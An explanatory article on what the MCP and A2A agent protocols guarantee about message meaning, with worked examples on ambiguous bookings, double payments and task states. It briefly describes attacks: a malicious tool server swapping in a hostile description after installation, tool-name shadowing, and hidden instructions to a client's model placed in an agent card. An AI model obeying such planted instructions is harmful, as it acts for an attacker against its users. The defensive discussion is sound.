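# What Agent Interoperability Protocols Guarantee, and the Failures of Meaning They Leave Open

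## Messages, schemas and meaning

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. Agents call tools, which are functions that a server offers, such as a weather lookup or a payment, and they hand work to other agents, often built by other companies. Agent interoperability protocols are the shared rules for these exchanges. They specify how messages are sent and structured, so that two programs can connect without custom code even if their developers have never been in contact, but they specify much less about what the messages mean.

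Suppose a traveller's assistant sends a travel agent program the request "Book a flight to Springfield". The message arrives complete, every field has the right type, and the program books a seat to Springfield, Illinois, but the traveller wanted Springfield, Massachusetts. *Beyond Message Passing*, a survey of agent protocols by Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), uses this request to point out that a human travel agent would have asked which Springfield the traveller meant.

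In this exchange, the message arrived and had the agreed form, but the two sides did not understand the same thing by it. Yuan and colleagues assign these three matters to a communication layer, a syntactic layer and a semantic layer, or more plainly, transport, form and meaning. Transport covers delivery, ordering, encryption and recovery from lost data. Form covers the fields of a message, the error codes and the states that a piece of work can pass through. Meaning covers the outcome the sender intends, the units and identifiers behind the values, and any procedure for clarifying an ambiguous request.

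When a sender and receiver give the same valid message different meanings, the failure is usually called a semantic mismatch. It is hard to detect because it has no symptom. A lost message leads to a timeout and a malformed one to an error, but a booking for the wrong Springfield leads to a confirmation, which is itself a valid message.

### What the message consists of

A protocol is a set of rules that both sides follow when they exchange messages. Under HTTP, for example, a browser requests a page and the server answers with the page or with a numbered error. Most agent protocols run over HTTP and write their messages in JSON, a text notation for names and values, such as `{"city": "Springfield"}`. A remote procedure call is a message that asks a program elsewhere to run one of its functions and return the result. The Springfield request might look like this as a remote procedure call,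 with some metadata left out:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "book_flight",
            "arguments": {"destination": "Springfield",
                          "date": "2026-12-14"}}}
```

(The pattern is that of a call which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project printed with its July release, where the function was a search and the argument was "otters".)

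A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values of a message. The travel program could publish this one for its booking function:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"destination": {"type": "string"},
                "date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}},
 "required": ["destination", "date"]}
```

Schema validation automatically checks whether a message satisfies its schema. The Springfield call passes, and a call with no date fails. A call with the destination "Atlantis" also passes, because the schema only requires the destination to be a string.

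A more careful schema would catch Atlantis, but it could not catch every mistake. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines a schema as a description of a set of documents and a validator as a process that tests whether an input belongs to that set. The draft forbids validation rules to accept or reject an input because of anything besides the schema and the input itself, so a validator that follows it cannot consult the traveller's calendar to find out which Springfield has the meeting. A developer may add a separate check against outside data, but the draft does not cover it. Under the July 2026 draft, validators do not enforce even the `format` line above by default. They pass it to the application as a note, so "next Tuesday" would be accepted as a date unless someone had switched the check on.

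Two parties who agree only to use JSON have agreed on even less. TC39, the committee that standardises JavaScript, states in *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax* that the notation is not a complete specification of data interchange, and that producer and consumer must agree on the semantics separately. The syntax does not require the names in an object to be unique. An object that lists `destination` twice, once with Illinois and once with Massachusetts, is therefore well-formed JSON, though nobody should write one. In a newer version of their draft, Dusseault and colleagues leave a validator's behaviour undefined for such an object.

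Two other tools deal with meaning directly. One is a code system, which is a maintained list of identifiers with published definitions. In the list of airport codes, for example, "JFK" stands for one of the airports that serve New York. If the booking schema had accepted only airport codes, the travel program could not have picked the wrong city. The traveller's assistant would instead have had to turn "Springfield" into a code, and it could have chosen the wrong one.

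An ontology is a formal statement of the concepts in a domain and the logical relations between them, for instance "every flight booking has exactly one destination airport, and a city may have several airports". A program can infer from this that a request naming only a city does not specify which airport.

### What counts as a guarantee

A guarantee specifies who promises what, who checks it, and what happens if the check fails. A promise that nobody checks is only a convention, however firmly it is worded in a specification.

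| Layer | Who promises what | Who checks | What happens when the check fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transport | Network software on both sides delivers the message intact | The same software, using checksums and acknowledgements | A retry or a connection error |
| Form | The caller sends arguments that fit the published schema | A validator, typically on the server | The server returns an error and books nothing |
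| Meaning | Nobody promises anything | Nobody | The booking goes through |

The two companies could fill the last row by agreeing that destinations are always airport codes. Or the travel program could read back the city and state and wait for a yes before paying for anything. Either measure would be a semantic guarantee, meaning a rule or check that makes a class of semantic mismatches impossible or detectable. Neither would prevent or detect mismatches outside that class, such as a price in the wrong currency.

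Without such a guarantee, the receiving agent has to decide for itself how to handle an unclear request. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) describes three possible outcomes for a well-formed request for a flight to New York "next Tuesday": the agent guesses an airport and a date, asks for clarification, or rejects the request as too vague. Each question requires at least one more run of a language model, and the course of the conversation is hard to predict.

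The same team, which works at Cisco and is proposing a new protocol layer for meaning, also measured how much accuracy a model loses when it guesses instead of asking. On 57 flight requests that left the choice of airline open, Claude Sonnet got none right when it had to guess and 67% right when it could decide to ask. Under the proposed layer, the model marks each field as settled, ambiguous or missing, and each gap triggers a fixed query. That raised the score to 72%. These results probably overstate the benefit of asking, because a scripted responder gave the correct answer every time, and the team ran the test only once. When Fleming and colleagues hid the list of candidate airlines from the model, the score stayed at 72%. Noticing that a traveller has not named an airline takes no special knowledge. On open-domain questions with several valid readings, hiding the candidate readings cut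 accuracy from 51% to 35%, close to the 33% that guessing achieved. So a simple rule about asking may be enough for an omission, while an ambiguity of the Springfield kind seems to need someone to supply the possible readings.

### The protocols in use, and earlier attempts

Two protocols dominate in late 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to its tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to one another. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical layer and A2A as the horizontal one. Both belong to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, which took in A2A in August 2026.

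The Model Context Protocol team reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, and Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A. Both figures come from the protocols' promoters, and neither measures how many agents are exchanging work.

*The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several other candidates, including Agentic Resource Discovery, the Agent Network Protocol and a proposal to move agent traffic off HTTP, and quotes a Forrester analyst who calls the situation a "land grab". There has also been some consolidation, with IBM merging its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025.

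The problem of meaning is older than any of these. Electronic data interchange (EDI), the exchange of orders and invoices between companies as coded messages, left much of the meaning to agreements between the trading partners. In health care, the standards body HL7 defined message formats and later FHIR, a web-based standard whose fields can point to code systems such as LOINC for laboratory tests. Web ontologies were meant to publish the meaning along with the data, in languages that a program could reason over. FIPA-ACL, an agent language from around 2000, gave each message a formally defined intent, such as a request or a proposal, and a field naming the ontology in use. As Fleming and colleagues point out, that field was only a label. Agents that did not already share an ontology had no way to reconcile theirs.

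Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* that the work of supplying meaning has moved over three decades from the agent platform, as in FIPA-ACL, to the data, as in web ontologies, and now to the language model. They see the light design of MCP and A2A as a direct response to the earlier efforts, which struggled because annotating data was laborious and large groups had difficulty agreeing on an ontology. If they are right, the row in the table is empty because the designers chose to leave meaning to the model. Whether that was wise depends on how well models supply it.

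### How 18 protocols compare

The survey by Yuan and colleagues, the broadest comparison so far, rated 18 agent protocols on nine dimensions, three each for transport, form and meaning. The transport dimensions are the transport mechanism, streaming and security. The form dimensions are schema definition, lifecycle management and error handling. The meaning dimensions are clarification (whether the receiver can ask what a request meant), context alignment (whether the parties keep a shared background) and verification (whether anything checks that the result fits the intent). On each dimension, a protocol received a full mark for explicit support in the protocol, a partial mark for support that is indirect or depends on the implementation, and a cross for little or no support.

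Five of the 18 protocols show how much they vary. Two are MCP and A2A. The third, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), ties descriptions of agents to public web vocabularies. In the fourth, Agora, agents negotiate in ordinary language, write down what they agreed, and afterwards cite that document by its hash. The fifth, PXP, is for joint data analysis by a person and a model, and each message carries a prediction, an explanation and a tag such as RATIFY or REFUTE.

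| Dimension | MCP | A2A | ANP | Agora | PXP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transport mechanism | full | full | full | full | full |
| Streaming | full | full | partial | partial | none |
| Security | partial | full | full | full | partial |
| Schema definition | full | full | full | full | full |
| Lifecycle management | partial | full | partial | partial | full |
| Error handling | full | full | partial | partial | full |
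| Clarification | none | full | none | full | full |
| Context alignment | none | full | full | full | full |
| Verification | none | partial | full | full | full |

The five protocols make the field look better than it is. Across all 18, Yuan and colleagues found that support for transport and form was fairly mature, but support for meaning was "sparse and uneven". They rated more than half the protocols as lacking support for clarification. Context alignment was better supported, with eight protocols getting full marks. Where a protocol has no such mechanism, developers build their own in prompts, wrappers and adapters. Yuan and colleagues expect these workarounds to become a maintenance burden and to make systems less interoperable.

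The marks are based on how Yuan and colleagues, who call the table an "interpretive summary", read specifications and stated design goals. They did not run the protocols and count misunderstandings. The sample is also odd. It includes a theoretical model of robots agreeing on coordinates, and an entry called CrowdES that has a cross in all nine columns and is not described anywhere in the text. "Eight of 18" therefore describes only this list and should not be taken as a rate for protocols in use.

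The Springfield example reveals an inconsistency in the survey's scoring. Early in the survey, Yuan and colleagues use it to show that current protocols, such as MCP and A2A, lack built-in ways to repair a misunderstanding. Later they use it to illustrate how A2A repairs one, and they give A2A a full mark for clarification. MCP's cross on the same dimension seems harsh. The changelog that the Model Context Protocol (2025) project published in June 2025, well before the survey, already lists elicitation, which lets a server request more information during an interaction. Since the July 2026 release, a server that needs a confirmation or a missing parameter can answer a call with the status "input_required" and its questions, and the client then repeats the call with the answers attached.

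The two protocols seem closer on this point than a full mark and a cross suggest, because both allow the receiving program to ask for clarification. Yuan and colleagues write that an A2A agent that receives an ambiguous request "can issue a clarification query", and an MCP server can do much the same. This would be a guarantee in the sense above only if someone promised that the program would ask and someone checked that it did. A travel program that has not detected that there are two Springfields will not ask which one is meant.

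## What a tool call guarantees in the Model Context Protocol

The current version of the Model Context Protocol is named 2026-07-28, after its publication date. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version. In the specification, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks an option.

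In a tool call, a server offers the tools, a model picks one, and a client, which is part of the agent's application, exchanges messages with the server. The travel company in the Springfield example might run a server with one tool for booking flights and another for paying for them.

### Listing the tools

To find out what a server offers, the client sends the request `tools/list`, and a server with tools MUST answer with the ones available to that client. The entry for the booking tool might look like this:

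```json
{"name": "book_flight",
 "description": "Book a seat on a flight to a city.",
 "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
   "properties": {"destination": {"type": "string"},
                  "date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}},
   "required": ["destination", "date"]},
 "outputSchema": {"type": "object",
   "properties": {"booking_id": {"type": "string"},
                  "price": {"type": "number"}},
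   "required": ["booking_id", "price"]},
 "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": false}}
```

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* requires the input schema to be valid JSON Schema but makes the output schema and annotations optional. The description is free text that nobody checks for accuracy or completeness.

A server can also change a description later. It SHOULD notify clients that have subscribed to changes, but a client may keep using a stored copy for as long as the server's cache hint allows (five minutes in the specification's example). *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance that the US National Security Agency issued in May, describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use.

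Tool names SHOULD be unique within a server, but no rule requires them to be unique across servers. If the traveller's agent uses two servers that each offer a tool named `book_flight`, the client SHOULD distinguish them, for example by adding a server identifier as a prefix. A server's name for itself is not enough, because two servers may use the same one. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* adds that the protocol does not verify the name and version a server reports, so developers SHOULD NOT rely on them for security decisions. Attackers can exploit duplicate tool names. According to the NSA, clients often could not specify exactly which tool they wanted, and an outside server's tool could replace a legitimate one.

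### The model's choice

The client passes the list to the model, which decides which tool to call, if any, based on the conversation and the tool descriptions. No rule covers the quality of that decision. The specification recommends only that a person SHOULD be able to refuse the call.

Annotations can help a client decide when to involve that person. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reviewed them in a blog post in March. Four of them describe how a tool behaves:

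| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value if absent | What a client might do if true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may do more than add something | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | true | Examine the output for untrusted content |

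The defaults are cautious. If the travel company publishes its payment tool without annotations, a client is supposed to assume that the tool may be destructive and that repeating a call is unsafe.

A server can still set `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that deletes files. Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The reviewers settled on a compromise in which clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides which servers to trust. Most clients trust any server the user has installed, which weakens the rule considerably. Many servers also publish no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. As of March, no client showed annotations in its approval prompts. The closest equivalent in production was GitHub's read-only mode,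 which about 17% of users had switched on.

### The call, the result and the errors

Once the model has chosen a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. Over HTTP, the client MUST also copy the name into a header so that load balancers and gateways can route the request without reading its body. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server that processes the body MUST compare the name in the header with the name in the body and reject the request if they differ. This guarantee is complete, but it covers only whether the two names match.

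The server MUST validate the arguments as well, but "Springfield" still passes.

If a tool has an output schema, the server MUST return structured results that fit it, but the client only SHOULD check them. A client that skips the check may pass a malformed result to the model without anyone noticing. If a tool has no output schema, the result may be plain text, which the model has to interpret. Even a checked result can mislead. For example, the schema above accepts a price of 180 with no currency.

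A server that returns structured data SHOULD also repeat it as text for older clients. The rules for tools do not require anyone to compare the two versions, although the rules for headers strictly require such a comparison. If a bug put 180 in the text and 1,800 in the data, the model might read one figure while the application used the other.

MCP has two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request was faulty, for example because it named an unknown tool, or the server failed. It arrives as a JSON-RPC error with a numeric code, and the client MAY show it to the model. A tool execution error means the tool could not do what the request specified, for example because a departure date was in the past. It arrives inside an ordinary result with the field `isError` set to true. The client SHOULD pass it to the model, which can correct the arguments and try again.

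The boundary between execution errors and protocol errors is unclear for invalid arguments. The page on tools lists a date in the wrong format as an execution error, but a draft of the Model Context Protocol schema reference from May listed invalid tool arguments under protocol error -32602. If a server follows the draft, the client may never show the model what was wrong with the date.

Client software that checks only a result's type can also mistake a failure for a success. The *Overview* defines a result of type `complete` as one whose request completed successfully, but the specification's example of a rejected departure date has that type, with `isError` set to true. If a tool makes a booking for the wrong Springfield, neither kind of error occurs.

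### Handles in place of sessions

Until July 2026, a client could open a session with a handshake, and the server could store what had happened earlier in that session. A shop's server could offer `add_item` and `checkout` without mentioning a basket, because each session had its own. The Model Context Protocol proposal that abolished sessions uses this as its standard example.

Every request now has to contain all the information the server needs to process it, and a server MUST NOT rely on earlier requests for context. The benefit is mainly operational, because any copy of a server can answer any request and a company can spread traffic over many machines without a shared session store. InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026) points out that other layers then have to handle application state, retries and protection against duplicate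 effects.

One of those layers is the model. A shop's server can now offer a tool called `create_basket`, which returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model has to include this handle in every later call about that basket. The protocol has no concept of a handle, so a validator treats it as an ordinary string and accepts a call that uses the wrong basket's handle. If the traveller has one basket for a family holiday and another for a business trip, the model could confuse the two handles and add the business flight to the family basket. The server's permission check would not catch this error, because both baskets belong to the same traveller.

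*Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 servers on AWS* (Akuma, 2026) describes a reference design for Amazon's cloud that ties each handle to an owner, a kind of object and an expiry time. The server rejects calls that do not match. This check catches a basket handle in a field meant for a booking, but not a call that uses the wrong one of two baskets with the same owner.

The specification's advice on handles is non-normative, so a server can ignore it and still conform. It advises developers to state a handle's lifetime in the description of the tool that creates it, for example "baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity". The protocol has no standard field for the lifetime, so the client's software cannot check it. The model has to read the sentence, remember it and keep track of the time. If the model fails to do so, the server should return an execution error that mentions the expiry, and the model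 can create a new basket and refill it.

In its post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) argues that visible handles are an improvement because a model can reason about them and combine them across tools, which it could not do with session state hidden in the transport. This is plausible, but the post gives no figures on how often models lose or confuse handles. Such mistakes were unlikely when ordinary software copied the session identifier from one request to the next.

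### A payment sent twice

The July version also changed what happens when a connection breaks. A server can stream its response, with progress notices before the final result. Earlier versions let a client resume a broken stream and collect the messages it had missed. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a broken stream now loses the request, and clients MUST send it again as a new request with a new identifier.

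Suppose that the traveller's agent pays 180 euros for the flight:

1. The client sends a `tools/call` for `pay_booking` with request identifier 7, booking `bk_42` and the amount 180.
2. The server charges the traveller's card.
3. The connection breaks before the result reaches the client.
4. The server MUST treat the closed stream as a cancellation of request 7. It SHOULD stop work, but the work is already done, and it MUST NOT send any further message about the request.
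5. The client sends the same payment again as request 8.
6. The server receives a valid request with a new identifier and charges the card again.
7. The client receives the result of request 8, which confirms a payment of 180 euros.

The traveller has paid 360 euros and the agent reports 180, although every message was valid and both programs followed the rules. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) addresses the race in step 4. If a cancellation arrives after processing has finished, the server MAY ignore it, and both sides MUST handle such races "gracefully". The document does not require the server to refund the payment. A slow payment can lead to the same double charge without a network failure, because a client SHOULD also close the stream when a request exceeds its time limit.

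The MUST in the changelog probably concerns how to retry, not whether to, since the cancellation page lets a client stop waiting and do nothing more. But a developer who takes the changelog literally will build a client that repeats payments automatically.

Repeating the payment would be harmless if it were idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. For example, setting the number of seats to two is idempotent, but adding a seat is not. The specification covers this property only through `idempotentHint`. The hint is false by default, so a cautious client would not repeat an unannotated payment, but it would not know whether the first attempt had gone through. If the hint is true, the client has only the server's claim to rely on. In the March post, the Model Context Protocol project suggests that an annotation that is useful only if it is true should be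 an enforced contract, not a hint. An annotation marking a payment as safe to repeat seems to be such a case.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key. The caller creates a unique key before its first attempt and sends it again with every retry. The server stores the key with the result, and if it receives the key again, it returns the stored result without charging the card. MCP's schema has no field for such a key. MarlzRana's *wip* (2026), a code contribution from March, would have added one to the official Python software kit, but a maintainer closed it the same day because the schema lacked the field. The maintainer said the project had deferred idempotency keys to a later proposal, which nobody had yet filed. The July changelog does not list one.

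Sources disagree on who should enforce idempotency. The NSA wrote in May that MCP does not directly enforce it and that the task falls to the client. Munjal, in slides for an MCP developer summit in June, insisted that only the server can enforce it. In practice it takes both, because the client has to reuse the idempotency key and the server has to remember it.

Akuma built this remedy into the reference design, whose tools open datasets and page through them. The server stores a fingerprint of the arguments with each key. When a caller reuses a key, the server returns the recorded response if the arguments match and an error if they don't. Akuma points out that a server can conform to MCP without keeping these records, and that its caller may then be unable to tell whether a call succeeded if the response is lost. The records expire with the handles, after 15 minutes in the supplied configuration,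 and Akuma warns against treating them as a permanent ledger. Payments would need records that last longer.

Because the protocol has no field for the key, the key has to be an ordinary tool argument, and the model normally writes those arguments. The key stays the same if the client re-sends the identical call. But if the client reports a failure and the model writes a new call, the new call may have a different key, and the server will then charge the card again.

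An optional extension called Tasks helps with part of the problem. A server can answer a call with a task handle, which the client can use to request the status repeatedly, so losing a status reply does no harm. But if the reply containing the handle is lost, the client can't look the task up. The redesigned extension has no request for listing tasks because the project saw no safe way, without sessions, to limit the list to the right caller.

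### When the server asks

A server MAY answer a call with an `input_required` result. If the travel company's server knew of both Springfields, it could send this one:

```json
{"resultType": "input_required",
 "inputRequests": {"which_city": {
   "method": "elicitation/create",
   "params": {"mode": "form",
     "message": "Which Springfield?",
     "requestedSchema": {"type": "object",
       "properties": {"city": {"type": "string",
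         "enum": ["Springfield, Illinois",
                  "Springfield, Massachusetts"]}},
       "required": ["city"]}}}},
 "requestState": "(opaque string)"}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) lets a server ask this kind of question, called elicitation, only if the client has declared support for it. The client MUST obtain the answer before it retries. It then sends a new request with a new identifier, the original arguments, the answer and an exact copy of `requestState`. That string contains whatever the server needs to resume, so the server need not store anything while it waits. The server MUST NOT assume that the client will retry.

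The rules for `requestState` partly address the payment problem, but only in exchanges where the server has sent a `requestState` string. The server SHOULD give the string a short expiry time and tie it to one user and one request, but these measures do not limit it to a single use. If the traveller confirms a payment and the response gets lost, the client can submit the same confirmation again. A server that needs to accept a given string at most once MUST enforce that itself.

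The new pattern makes it easier for a server to ask the user a question, which the protocol calls elicitation. In the Model Context Protocol release post, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, writes that its server already ran without sessions and so could not easily use elicitation before. The company now wants its tools to ask users to confirm the cost before creating a project, and to confirm a query that would delete data before running it.

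A server asks the user for more information only if its developer has written code for it to do so. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the guide for the official Ruby kit, includes a greeting tool that asks for the user's name if the request doesn't contain it. Detecting a missing name takes one line of code. To detect that "Springfield" is ambiguous, the travel company's developer would have to write code that looks it up in a list of cities and stops if there are several matches. The protocol does not forbid the server from booking the first match instead. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the guide for the Python kit, lists a choice, a confirmation and a credential as typical things to ask for. A developer can usually foresee the need for these when writing the tool, but cannot foresee every ambiguous word that a traveller might use.

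The developer could instead make the tool read back every booking and wait for confirmation. However, the Model Context Protocol project reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction. The traveller also might not see the question. In the specification's outline of the pattern, the client gathers the information "from the user or other sources", and the server cannot tell which. If the agent's application let the model pick a Springfield, the server would receive a valid answer and book the flight.

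### What the wider schema support added

Since July, tool schemas may use every keyword of the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema. An input schema must still describe an object, but it can now contain alternatives, conditions and reusable definitions, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change. An output schema can describe any JSON value, such as a list of flights or a single number.

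Conditions are useful for the Springfield problem. If the booking tool had fields for country and state, the travel company could add this rule:

```json
{"if": {"properties": {"country": {"const": "US"}},
        "required": ["country"]},
 "then": {"required": ["state"]}}
```

A request for Springfield in the US with no state would then fail validation, and the model would have to supply one. It could ask the traveller, or fill in Illinois and try again. The rule turns an ambiguity into a missing field, which is much easier to detect, but validation does not show whether the traveller named the state or the model guessed it.

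JSON Schema also lets a schema refer to a definition at a web address, so airlines and travel companies could share one definition of an airport code. For security reasons, MCP software MUST NOT fetch such definitions automatically, although developers MAY offer fetching as a setting that is off by default. A travel company that wants its schema to work everywhere therefore has to copy the shared definition into the schema, and MCP has no mechanism to synchronize the copies.

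### Guarantees and remaining gaps

| What the specification provides | Who checks | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A server with tools lists them on request, with input schemas | The client | Descriptions can be wrong, incomplete or out of date |
| Tool names should be unique within a server | Nobody has to | Two servers can offer the same name, and server identity is self-reported |
| The tool name in the header matches the one in the body | The server, which must reject a mismatch | The model may have picked the wrong tool |
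| Arguments fit the input schema | The server | "Springfield" is a valid string |
| Structured results fit the output schema, if there is one | The client, if it follows the recommendation | Many meanings, such as currencies, may appear only in prose or not at all |
| Annotations describe a tool's behaviour | Nobody; the client decides whether to trust the server | A false `readOnlyHint` or `idempotentHint` looks like a true one |
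| A handle links one call to the next | The server, if its developer follows the advice | The model can pass a valid handle for the wrong basket |
| A client re-sends a lost request under a new identifier | Nobody has to check whether the first call took effect | The server may charge the card twice |
| A server may ask for missing information | The tool's developer decides when to ask | The server may not notice the ambiguity, and the model may answer for the user |

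## What delegation guarantees in Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent gives two agents a shared vocabulary for delegating work, so both sides know what a task is, how to cancel it and when it has ended. The Linux Foundation's April 2026 statement, *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, calls this "a common semantic model". That fairly describes how agents handle tasks, but the protocol does not define what any particular task is about, so a task that mentions "Springfield" is as ambiguous in A2A as it is in MCP.

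Suppose the traveller's assistant delegates the whole booking to the travel company's agent instead of calling a booking tool. In A2A, the assistant is the client and the travel company's agent is the server, also called the remote agent.

### The agent card and its skills

The client usually starts by fetching the agent card, the JSON document in which an A2A agent states its identity, skills, addresses and authentication requirements. The card has a fixed path on the company's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The travel company's card might look like this:

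```json
{"name": "Trip Desk",
 "description": "Books flights for travellers.",
 "version": "2.1.0",
 "supportedInterfaces": [
   {"url": "https://trips.example.com/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}],
 "capabilities": {"streaming": true},
 "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
 "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
 "skills": [
   {"id": "book-flight",
    "name": "Flight booking",
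    "description": "Finds and books a flight to a city.",
    "tags": ["travel", "flights"],
    "examples": ["Book a flight to Boston on 3 May"],
    "inputModes": ["text/plain"],
    "outputModes": ["application/json"]}]}
```

In version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, every skill must have an identifier, a name, a description and tags. It can also have example requests, media types (standard labels for data formats) and security requirements. None of these fields holds a schema for inputs or outputs, and the specification defines no others for a skill. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the same protocol definitions, lists the same fields. An MCP tool, by contrast, must have an input schema. A client can tell from the media type `application/json` that the booking will arrive as JSON, but not whether the fare will be in a field called `price` or `total`.

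The specification's sample card shows how a developer might work around this. The card is for a route planner that accepts JSON, and it describes the expected fields only through an example request with two pairs of coordinates and the preference `avoid_ferries`. The skill's description mentions avoiding tolls, so a client might guess that `avoid_tolls` is also valid, but it has no list of accepted preferences to check.

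A message has no standard field for naming a skill, either. The client describes what it wants, and the remote agent works out which skill applies. The software company Clix uses its own convention, in which the client puts an entry such as `"skill": "create-user"` in the message's data. A client written for another company's agent would not include this entry.

A client can ask for a particular output format by putting a schema in a message's free-form metadata. In the specification's example, a client asks for a list of support tickets this way and gets back JSON that matches the schema, though as a text string. Agents don't have to read such a schema. Extensions can define typed metadata, but they are optional.

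Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a two-part guide for developers, describes skills as what a routing agent reads to decide where to send work. In part 2, Ghumare says that A2A has no semantics for skills, so matching a task to an agent takes either a model call or a routing table that the developer maintains. The omission is partly practical, since an agent that takes open-ended requests in ordinary language could hardly list every valid input in advance.

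### What a signature on the card proves

A company can sign its card. It removes the signature field and certain default values, puts the rest into a canonical form with a fixed field order, and signs the result with a private key. The client prepares the card the same way and checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the agent's address since the signing.

Signing a card helps against shadowing, an attack that Ghumare reports from work by the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that clients send their tasks to the attacker. A signature exposes the copy only if the client knows whose key to expect. The signature can include a web address for the public key, so an attacker can sign the false card with a new key and point clients to that one. A client can keep a store of trusted keys for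 companies it already knows. A valid signature from one of those keys shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since.

A valid signature does not show that the card is accurate. If the travel company's agent can book only domestic flights but is described as booking flights to any city, the signature is still valid. It is also valid if the card's owner hid instructions to the client's model in the description.

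Signing an agent card is also optional, and clients are advised (SHOULD) but not required to verify a signature before trusting a card. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, which documents a tool that checks whether agents can use a website, treats unsigned cards as acceptable.

### Choosing an interface and a version

The card lists the agent's addresses in order of preference, each with a protocol version and a binding, which is a way of encoding A2A messages for a particular transport. The client picks the first entry it supports. A2A defines three standard bindings, and an agent that offers several MUST make them behave equivalently.

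The client MUST state the protocol version it uses in every request, for example with the header `A2A-Version: 1.0`. The agent MUST either follow that version's rules or return `VersionNotSupportedError`. If the header is missing, the agent MUST assume version 0.3.

The default matters because 1.0, which the project froze in March 2026, changed many names in the messages. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, a copy of the project's migration notes, lists the new name of every state. For example, `completed` became `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` and `input-required` became `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED`. Mixing versions will often cause an immediate error, since the operations have new names too (`message/send` is now `SendMessage`).

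A partial upgrade is harder to notice. Clix accepts requests marked as version 1.0, but its documentation still lists the task states in lowercase, such as `completed`. A client that waits for `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` might therefore keep waiting after the task has finished.

The project's own documents are inconsistent. One example in the specification pairs the 1.0 operation name `SendMessage` with a version 0.3 header, and several others omit the header but show 1.0 state names in the response. The field for status updates is `taskStatusUpdate` in the migration notes but `statusUpdate` in the specification. Since clients SHOULD ignore fields they don't recognise, a client built from the notes could miss every update without reporting an error.

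Companies have also upgraded at different times. The official JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 only in July, according to Ghumare, and MuleSoft moved from version 0.3 on 3 August, according to its *A2A Connector Release Notes*. In August, Vectara's *A2A Protocol* still described version 0.3 cards and messages.

### Sending the message

The assistant now sends its request. Without the JSON-RPC wrapper, it looks like this:

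```json
{"message": {
   "messageId": "msg-1",
   "role": "ROLE_USER",
   "parts": [{"text": "Book a flight to Springfield on 14 December"}]}}
```

The agent can answer with a task, which is A2A's unit of delegated work, or with a plain message if the request needs no tracking.

The specification contradicts itself on when this answer arrives. Its description of `SendMessage` requires the operation to "return immediately", and its passage on asynchronous processing is consistent with that. But `returnImmediately` defaults to false, and when it is false, the agent MUST wait until the task has ended or needs something from the client.

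The second rule is the one to follow because the specification names the protocol's definition file as the sole authority on the content of requests and responses, and Google Cloud's reference for those definitions includes the rule about waiting. Implementers also read it this way. Corti's *Send message* documents the call as blocking by default, and Ghumare names this default as the most likely reason agent calls time out.

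A timeout can cause the same duplicate-payment problem as in MCP. The agent creates the task's identifier and returns it in its response, so a client that stops waiting does not have it. The client can list its tasks and look for the booking, or send the message again and risk buying a second ticket. A2A is better equipped for this than MCP because every message has a `messageId` that could serve as an idempotency key, but using it to detect duplicates is optional for agents (a MAY in the specification). Setting `returnImmediately` to true reduces the risk because the client then receives the identifier before the work is done.

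### States and forbidden moves

A task is always in one of nine states, whose full names begin with `TASK_STATE_`:

| State | What the agent reports | What the client can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `SUBMITTED` | It has acknowledged the task | Wait or request cancellation |
| `WORKING` | It is processing the task | Wait or request cancellation |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | It needs more input | Reply within the same task |
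| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | It needs a credential or an approval | Arrange it, negotiate or refuse |
| `COMPLETED` | It has finished successfully | Start a new task |
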